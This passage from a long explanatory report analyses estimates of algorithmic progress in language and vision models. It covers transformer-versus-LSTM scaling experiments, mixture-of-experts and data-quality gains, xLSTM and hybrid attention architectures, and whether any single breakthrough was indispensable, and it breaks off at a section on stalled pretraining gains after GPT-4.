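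The transformer has an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This equals nearly two years of average progress. The gain was almost the same at 10²² FLOP (6.6) as at 10²⁵ (7.2), largely because switching to a transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage in the formula. If the transformer's advantage grows with model size, the extra gain can only appear in the formula as an effect of time.

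Ho and colleagues knew about this problem and tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred version, so the published record fits either explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores, could not determine which is right either, because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute.

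### The earlier record in vision

Before such estimates existed for language, Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same years. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in the comparison, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown attribute the overall gain partly to batch normalisation and residual connections.

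The figure of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30.

The choice of accuracy target matters even more. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the estimated pace of algorithmic progress in vision varies about tenfold between easy and difficult targets, because an early design might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match the best current ones. Hernandez and Brown's target was a 2012 level of accuracy, which is easy by later standards.

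### Developers choose their compute

Another problem with estimates from published models is that the formula assumes all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that some developers have better algorithms than others, which probably influences how much compute and data they use. If the developers with the best algorithms use less data because they can lead the field without more, data will look less useful than it is, and the formula will attribute too much of the improvement to time. If those developers also have the largest datasets, the error will be in the opposite direction.

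Whitfill simulated a negative and a positive correlation between hidden quality and dataset size, with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5 and 16.5 per cent when it was +0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data, β, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues obtained about 0.04. An exponent that is too low understates how much more data improves a model, and Whitfill's first-pass calculation is that this could overstate the rate of progress ninefold. Applying that correction to the whole trend would reduce the nine-year gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold.

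Such a large correction is hard to believe. Whitfill warns that the exponents may differ for many other reasons, and an obvious one is the missing term for unavoidable loss. Much of a language model's loss is unavoidable, so a formula that treats all of it as reducible must have a smaller exponent to fit the same results. Still, the objection makes experiments more valuable, because an experimenter can vary the algorithm and the compute independently.

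### Retraining old designs

Gundlach and colleagues ran small-scale experiments, completing the final ones in three days on eight Nvidia V100s. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is poor by current standards, but every variant could reach it.

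Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU, an activation function now common in language models, improved on its predecessor by a factor of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position, improved on the original transformer's method by a factor of 1.44. The largest gain from a single change to the transformer's design, a factor of 1.87, came from placing the normalisation before each block instead of after it.

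The combined gain from several changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since the 2017 transformer gives 3.55, but a model with all four older parts needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. When the comparison started from an LSTM, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works worse in a modern design than it did in its original one. If so, studies that test one change at a time and multiply the results will overstate total progress.

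Including rough estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts layers (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) raised the total to about 76x, still a tiny fraction of 22,000x.

Gundlach's team then varied model size. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each type of network. They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 from the lowest loss each type could reach at a given amount of compute, then fitted a curve to the results.

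| Network | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The modern transformer's lead over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29-fold at larger sizes. The fitted exponents imply that this increase requires about thirty times as much compute. The 2017 and modern transformers have almost the same exponent, so the design changes between them gave roughly the same gain at every size tested.

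### How a small difference in slope becomes a large gain

Let *C* be the compute spent on the old method, and suppose its loss above the floor is *aC*^(−α). The new method's loss above the floor is *bC*′^(−β), where *C*′ is the compute spent on it. They match when

*bC*′^(−β) = *aC*^(−α)

Solving for the new method's compute gives

*C*′ = (*b*/*a*)^(1/β) × *C*^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

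*C*/*C*′ = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing as long as both curves hold. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss.

Suppose the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁴ FLOP. With α = 0.075 and β = 0.10, the exponent is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the gain grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in the old method's compute.

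| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 10²² | 10²⁰ | 100 |
| 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 1,000 |

A researcher who compared the methods only at 10¹⁴ FLOP would see no benefit from the new one, and at 10¹³ FLOP it would look worse.

Developers run the new method, so it is often more useful to express the gain in terms of *C*′. In the example, the gain grows as *C*′^(1/3), because it rises tenfold when the new method's compute rises a thousandfold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on competition between large and small developers, notes that a change in the exponent is equivalent to faster growth in compute. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, the new method improves results as much as the old one would if compute grew by a factor of 4.5^(4/3), or about 7.4, each year.

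### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they give for a leading training run in 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column shows each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
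| Changes with the same gain at every size | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930, and the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for a 2026 conference still has that figure.

A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. Ho's team estimated a 22,000-fold gain, 6.5 times as large, over only nine years from 2014, so the gap would be wider over equal periods. Halving the necessary compute every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would give a gain of about 90,000-fold.

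The studies' estimates for the transformer also differ sharply. At roughly the same amount of compute, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.6, while the experiments imply a gain in the hundreds. Part of the difference probably arises because Ho and colleagues' formula spreads the transformer's growing lead over the years when developers scaled it up.

### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a developer adopts the new method from the worked example, never improves it and multiplies its compute by 4.5 every year. Its efficiency relative to the old method rises by 65 per cent a year (a factor of 4.5^(1/3)), even though its efficiency relative to the new method stays constant.

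Gundlach and colleagues found almost exactly this contrast when they considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

Both numbers are correct. The 63 per cent figure measures how quickly someone still training LSTMs would fall behind, not the rate of invention. A forecaster who assumed that compute had stopped growing but still projected this figure forward would predict more progress than the methods behind it could produce.

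The amount of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, it is about 155-fold over 2012 to 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which covers a more recent period, puts the doubling time of efficiency at about 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 7 months with compute growing as it actually did.

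Small developers have therefore gained much less from the transformer than large ones, even though the architecture is public. An academic group that never trains beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP has benefited from less algorithmic progress than a company training at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP per run, according to Epoch AI, so reaching the 2023 figure means extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the result.

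Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by changing that difference by 25 per cent in either direction. When they kept the curves in agreement with the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the slope, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test overstates the uncertainty, because it also changes the predicted losses in the range where they had measurements. But even the first test's range includes both the original estimate of 6,930 and Ho's 22,000, so the agreement between the studies is weak evidence for either estimate.

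The points fit the curves very closely, and the statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001. A bigger risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Gundlach's team took most of their settings from a strong LSTM study published in 2017 and tuned the learning rate at eleven sizes. They also checked a two-layer version, which did worse than the one-layer network at every size. But they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas transformer developers have had years to learn which settings work at which size. Poor tuning can distort an exponent, as in Kaplan's recipe, where poorly tuned small models made the exponent for model size much too steep.

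Some details may have favoured the transformer. It could use up to 128 tokens of context, while the LSTM's error signals travelled back through only 32 tokens during training. The LSTM was also a generic design of the kind available in 2012, so improved recurrent networks may have a different slope. But 128 tokens is very short, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts.

The models were also so small that an unusually large share of their parameters went to representing tokens. Gundlach's team used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a network 64 numbers wide needs 3.2 million parameters just to represent them. In a large model, nearly all the parameters are in the layers that process the tokens.

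Evidence from other fields is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues report that Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling. Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with transformer-LSTM hybrids in translation and found little difference in how they improved with more data.

Gundlach's team calculated the Chinchilla part of the estimate, rather than measuring it in an experiment. They used Hoffmann's formula with the original constants, which Besiroglu's team later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.4 instead of 3.7. The total should stay the same, because the transformers in the experiments already had enough training text, but more of it would come from the architecture. Ho and colleagues separately estimated a Chinchilla gain of 2 to 4 for the leading models of their time.

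The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least over the range tested. Its size in a modern training run is much less certain. The estimate is 3,360, but the true figure could be anywhere from several hundred to tens of thousands.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach's team took a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models from earlier studies, without training any such models themselves, and assumed it was the same at every size. For the best designs, the gain now looks larger than twofold and seems to grow with size.

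For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models choose which separate parts of the network, called experts, process each token. The team found that the advantage of these models over dense ones grew with compute, following a power law, and also grew as each token used a smaller share of the experts. For a design that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts at a time, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP.

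They checked the prediction with a model that had 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active per token. After training on a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that was trained on the same text using about seven times as much compute. However, the dense model was trained on about eight times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio suggests for its size, so a larger dense model trained on fewer tokens might have used the same compute more effectively. Even so, the comparison was at least a thousand times the scale of the ablations.

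Forethought cites another study with an even higher estimate, a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and concludes that mixture-of-experts is a scale-dependent advance, though the exponent is uncertain. Replacing Gundlach's factor of 2 with 7 would raise the 2023 total from 3,360 to about 12,000. A factor of 7 is probably too high for 2023, since Gundlach and colleagues point out that better ways of scaling the number of experts came later. For runs in 2026, a factor of 2 is probably too low.

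### Better data

Neither approach isolates the effect of data quality. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models used the same text more efficiently or had better text. The 3,360-fold estimate excludes data quality because losses on different datasets are hard to compare.

An experiment published in September 2026 avoided that difficulty by comparing test scores. It combined publicly known model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from a collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to a much larger one that a trained classifier had selected. The score was an average over ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

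At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer model recipes a gain of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44, so measuring them one at a time again overstated the combined effect.

The experiment is good evidence that data contributed more than small design changes did, for small models on tests of this kind. It provides little evidence about the transformer or Chinchilla's recipe, because every model was a transformer and the experimenters chose the best balance of size and data for each combination. The tests may also have favoured the newer datasets, because educational web text resembles multiple-choice questions more than ordinary web text does.

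The gain from selecting data may also shrink as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. Each model made many passes over its dataset. The smallest, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with the unfiltered text. Large models could also learn from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

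In the derivation's terms, the gain from filtering falls with compute and eventually drops below 1. This may not happen soon. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text will become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. They studied models that have run out of new text and must repeat it. A developer with plenty of text left and a limited budget still has good reason to filter it.

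Learning from a larger model's output, as in distillation, can also make a small model look extremely efficient. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. That 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, has since argued in an essay for Epoch AI that better data and scale dependence both explain much of the measured progress. Published estimates of that progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error margins. Ho's best guess, which also covers the stages after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a gain of about a millionfold, which is hard to explain by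 the modest differences in their design. Ho doubts that scale dependence explains all of it, because models also improved during a recent year in which training compute grew little. Better data would explain that improvement more easily.

### Progress since the transformer

If the transformer and Chinchilla's recipe account for most of the gain, progress since then should look slow when compute is fixed. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a way to check this. Entrants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100s. The organisers also fix the data, and every record comes with its code and timings.

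*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses these records to estimate that efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2, or roughly 30-fold in total from 2019 to 2026. The gains were about the same in large models as in small ones, though slightly bigger in small ones, so the contest shows no sign of another advance like the transformer. Including an uncertain tenfold gain from better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

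The rate of 1.6 is almost the same as the 1.58 that the earlier experiments imply at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the match is partly a coincidence. Those experiments cover 2012 to 2023 and include the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while the contest began with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain, while the contest's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some useful advances and that some contest entries rely on tricks that work only for this task.

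Steven Byrnes reached a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) by adding up known advances. Byrnes attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, to better learning algorithms other than the transformer and Chinchilla's recipe. The estimate combines a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach's team measured, and a guess of 2 for anything they left out. Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of crediting the transformer's growing advantage to later years.

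As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2's scores with about $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The 600-fold saving could combine a sixfold fall in the price of computing, a fivefold gain from better learning algorithms, a 2.5-fold gain from better use of the hardware and an eightfold gain from data. These factors are guesses, and other combinations would fit equally well. But the example shows that costs can fall quickly without anyone discovering hundredfold improvements in how networks learn.

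Byrnes also suspects that some claims of faster progress, including Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year, count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication delays reduce their speed from 60 to 40 per cent of peak. If engineers restore it to 60 per cent, training becomes 1.5 times as fast. But anyone who calculates the growth in compute from the number of chips, assuming a constant share of peak speed, has already counted that improvement.

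Still, without the engineers' work, the extra chips would have been worth a third less. The September 2026 experimenters likewise argued that model research has done more to make large amounts of compute usable than to save compute in small runs. In the speedrun, improvements that did not reduce the number of FLOP made training only about 1.1 times as fast. But the contest started from well-optimised software and runs on eight chips, so entrants don't have to keep thousands of chips working together.

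## Was any one breakthrough indispensable?

Compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with the one it replaced. But to judge whether the growth in training compute depended on a breakthrough, we need to know what researchers would have used instead. GPT-3 was a transformer, but a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP might still have been useful without transformers.

Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect. If a rival method scales as well as the one the field adopted, the adopted method was probably replaceable. If several people found a method independently, as happened with backpropagation, it would have appeared without any one of them. A long delay between an idea and its first success suggests that the idea also needed something else, such as faster hardware.

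A replaceable method can still affect timing. If researchers had needed three more years to find a substitute, and training runs had stopped growing in the meantime, the largest runs would have been about 90 times smaller than with uninterrupted growth of 4.5-fold a year.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Image recognition allows the cleanest comparison because it already had a strong design, the ResNet, before transformers were applied to it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and treats them like words in a sentence. The vision transformer needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets.

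Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that many such comparisons used the original ResNet from 2015. They took NFNet, a convolutional network published at about the same time as the first vision transformers, and changed only simple settings such as the learning rate. They trained it on about 4 billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 AI chips. The loss fell along a power law, as it does for language models. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared the results with those published for transformers.

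| Model | Type | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison is close but not exact. The transformers had trained on a smaller version of the dataset, with 3 billion images, and on older TPU-v3 chips, so Smith and his co-authors had to estimate how many TPU-v4 hours the transformers would have needed. NFNet also suits the TPU-v4. On a TPU-v3, its largest version would apparently have needed about 250,000 core-hours, more than the 210,000 that ViT-g/14 took. Which design is more efficient therefore depends partly on the chip.

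Attention may still help somewhat. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines convolution with attention, and one version nearly matched an earlier NFNet using half the training time and parameters. But growth in training compute makes up for a twofold disadvantage in only about six months, and for even a fourfold one in less than a year. Convolutional networks could probably have supported much larger training runs in vision if transformers had never been applied to images.

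This conclusion is harder to extend to the frontier, where most of the largest runs train language models. Even at the chips' peak speed, 110,000 core-hours comes to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's total.

NFNet also does without two other breakthroughs, batch normalisation and Adam. Smith's team trained it using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. They concluded that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes gradients back stably. Many designs meet that description, but the deep plain networks that ResNet replaced do not, because they did not train well enough.

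### A recurrent network that trains in parallel

For language, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a modern descendant of the LSTM. Its co-authors include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM.

In an ordinary LSTM, the gates at each step depend on the network's output at the previous step, so the steps have to run in order. The xLSTM's gates depend only on the current input to the layer. Its memory *S* then follows a rule of the form

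*S*ₜ = *a*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

and the computer can calculate every *a* and *b* beforehand. Two steps combine into one step of the same form:

*S*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*S*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

A chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. In principle, a text of 1,024 tokens takes about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 consecutive steps. This removes the main obstacle to training a recurrent network on many chips.

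Beck's team trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. All the runs together took about as much compute as training GPT-3. The xLSTMs reached a lower loss than the transformers for the same compute across the whole range.

The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute at a given size, not from learning more per parameter. The best models of both types had about the same loss at the same size, but an xLSTM uses less compute to combine information across tokens, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. This saving is smaller in wider models. At the text length used in the main experiments, 8,192 tokens, attention adds roughly two-thirds to the compute of a transformer 1,024 numbers wide, but less than 6 per cent for one as wide as GPT-3. Part of the xLSTM's lead may therefore disappear in larger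 models, unless they also train on longer texts.

The study measured only loss, and its transformers followed the design of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023 with a relatively resource-intensive form of attention. Some of the researchers also work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Still, the result differs sharply from the experiments in which an older kind of LSTM fell further behind the transformer as compute grew. Recurrence itself evidently doesn't prevent a language model from scaling well.

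### Models that mix attention and recurrence

A recurrent layer has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, so it can lose details that attention would find again. Many recent models therefore use both. The best controlled test is by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They took Olmo 3, a transformer from Ai2 with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a matrix *S* that links keys to values:

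*S*ₜ = *aS*ₜ₋₁(*I* − 2*bkk*ᵀ) + *vk*ᵀ

*k* is the current token's key, scaled to length 1, *v* is its value and *I* is the identity matrix. The network computes *a* and *b*, both between 0 and 1, for each token. The factor *a* makes old memories fade, and the bracket changes whatever *S* stored under *k*. The old value disappears if *b* is 0.5 and flips sign if *b* is close to 1. The sign flip lets the layer keep track of something like a switch that is flipped many times.

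In small tests on artificial programs, transformers quickly lost track of variables as the number of updates grew, while recurrent networks remained almost perfect. When looking up one entry in a list of 128, the recurrent network was right only 68 per cent of the time, while the transformer was almost always right. A hybrid of the two did well on both tasks.

At full size, Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU with 49 per cent fewer tokens, a gain of about 2. It scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding after pretraining (17.1 against 19.6), but higher after a further stage of training on selected data.

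Merrill and his co-authors also fitted scaling laws to transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids of up to about a billion parameters, and found no statistically clear difference between the exponents. With both exponents set to 0.22 for every design, the constant *B* in the data term *B*/*D*^β was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. The transformer therefore needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid to bring that term down to the same value. This looks like a fixed saving, unlike the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. For a larger run of 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 per cent interval includes zero.

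Developers have adopted hybrids at much larger scales. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. It has 69 linear-attention layers, which keep a fixed-size memory like Gated DeltaNet's, and only 24 ordinary attention layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Kimi (2026) reports that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain also reflects better data, a sparser mixture of experts and other changes, so it doesn't show how much the new layers contributed. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the 69 linear layers. Its other 24 layers look up at most 2,048 selected tokens at a time, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

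Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, counted hybrids among 58 model releases. They found none among the 6 from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026 up to late September. Their broad definition includes models that only mix short-range with long-range attention. Of the eleven leading open models they examined, five had recurrent or linear layers, but all eleven could look up individual earlier tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests why linear and attention layers work well together. In the hybrids it examined, the linear layers help form the query that the attention layers then use for retrieval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their architectures to show whether their strongest models are also hybrids.

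MiniMax, a Chinese developer, instead gave up its hybrid design. Its large hybrid's benchmark scores looked as good as those of a pure attention model, but Sun reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that at a larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax improved the hybrid on tests designed to detect this weakness but could not tell whether the fix would hold in bigger models, so it used full attention for its next model, M2. It also tried attention limited to nearby tokens. On a task of finding the most common words in a 128,000-token input, that version scored 72 and full attention scored 90, according to Raschka in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

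MiniMax's experience is a reason to be cautious about the xLSTM result, because architectures with similar losses or benchmark scores can still differ in abilities that nobody has tested. It is also a reason to think that it would be hard to do without attention in at least a few layers.

### What the newer rivals inherited

Most of these rivals appeared years after the transformer and borrowed from it. Beck's team trained xLSTM with AdamW and alternated its recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as in a transformer. Most of Olmo Hybrid's design, data and settings came from an existing transformer. In vision, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents a convolutional network that performs as well as similar-sized transformers, but its designers made it by modifying a ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer. These models show that a developer could now build a good model with little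 or no attention, but they are weak evidence that anyone would have built something as good by 2020 if the transformer had not existed.

Evidence from around 2017 is more relevant, and some of it suggests that a substitute for the transformer was close. Translation systems had combined attention with recurrent networks since 2014. The earliest example that Merrill and colleagues cite of making a recurrent network parallel by simplifying its gates dates from 2017. That December, researchers at Baidu published power-law curves for recurrent language models, so predictable scaling was not unique to transformers. Two years later, Stephen Merity trained a recurrent network with a single attention head on one graphics chip. It nearly matched the best language models after less than a day, according to *Language Modeling on One GPU*.

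None of this shows that a company would have spent millions of dollars scaling up one of these alternatives. Merity's model was small, and an advantage seen in small models can shrink or reverse as models get larger.

The transformer's success has also made later comparisons less fair to its rivals. Sun writes that software for linear attention is much less mature than software for full attention, and that without heavy optimisation many linear designs leave much of a chip's speed unused, even in training. They are also more sensitive to rounding errors. Engineers have spent years solving such problems for transformers. A fair test would have to remove the ideas in rival designs that were borrowed from the transformer and give those designs the same years of engineering, and nobody has done either.

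### Did compute come first?

A more radical view is that no particular method mattered much, because cheap computing would have made some method succeed. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the exponential fall in the cost of computing.

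Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, makes the related argument that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Hooker's main example is the long wait between backpropagation and the success of deep learning. Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986, and convolutional networks used it by 1989, but AlexNet did not win the ImageNet contest until 2012. Ordinary processors were poor at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Several groups built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these favoured logic programming, and none had enough customers to survive. Graphics chips succeeded because people bought them for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two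 processor cores and four graphics chips.

A rough calculation supports Hooker. If the computation a dollar buys had doubled every two years, AlexNet's training budget would have bought about 8,000 times less computation in 1986, and the run would have taken more than 120 years instead of five or six days. Switching to ReLU made a small test network learn only six times faster. Better methods and the training images together would not have been enough to produce AlexNet in the 1980s.

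After 2012, methods were more often the bottleneck. Training deep plain networks for longer did not fix them, but adding residual connections did. Extra chips could not speed up an LSTM's step-by-step processing. The hardware existed in both cases, but more of it helped little until someone found a better method.

Sutton's essay is compatible with this. He writes that computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". His lesson is about which kind of method wins in the end, and he says little about how long researchers need to find one. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

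Algorithms also shape hardware. Once neural networks became profitable, chipmakers designed products around matrix multiplication. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so makers prefer to serve methods that already have users. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can help create a market for new hardware by writing algorithms for it before it is widely available. But specialised chips can put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on graphics chips and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could similarly hold back text diffusion, another way of generating text.

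### What the successful designs share

NFNet, xLSTM, Olmo Hybrid and Kimi K3 differ in how they combine information from different parts of an image or text. But they all let gradients travel through many layers without vanishing, and they all do most of their work in large calculations that a chip can run in parallel. The growth of training compute probably depended on some method with these properties. There is much less evidence that it depended on the transformer, Adam or batch normalisation, since each is now absent from some strong models.

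Backpropagation has the best claim to being indispensable. No rival method replaces it, and the most obvious alternative would be far too slow for a large network. But at least five researchers or groups worked it out independently, so the field did not depend on any one of them. The transformer's main ingredients were already in circulation by 2017, and the uncertainty is mostly about how soon another team would have combined them into something as scalable. The evidence does not show whether this would have happened within a year or only after a decade.

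## What happened when pretraining gains slowed after 2023?

The years after GPT-4 are a recent test of what happens when an established use of compute stops producing much improvement. OpenAI's models hardly got better at predicting text between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They still became far more capable, mostly because developers had found another use for compute in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, but there isn't enough public evidence to establish why.

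### OpenAI's flat years

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models do not see in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards, even though the figures help competitors. OpenAI had relied on loss measurements for some time. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team preferred loss to task-based benchmarks.

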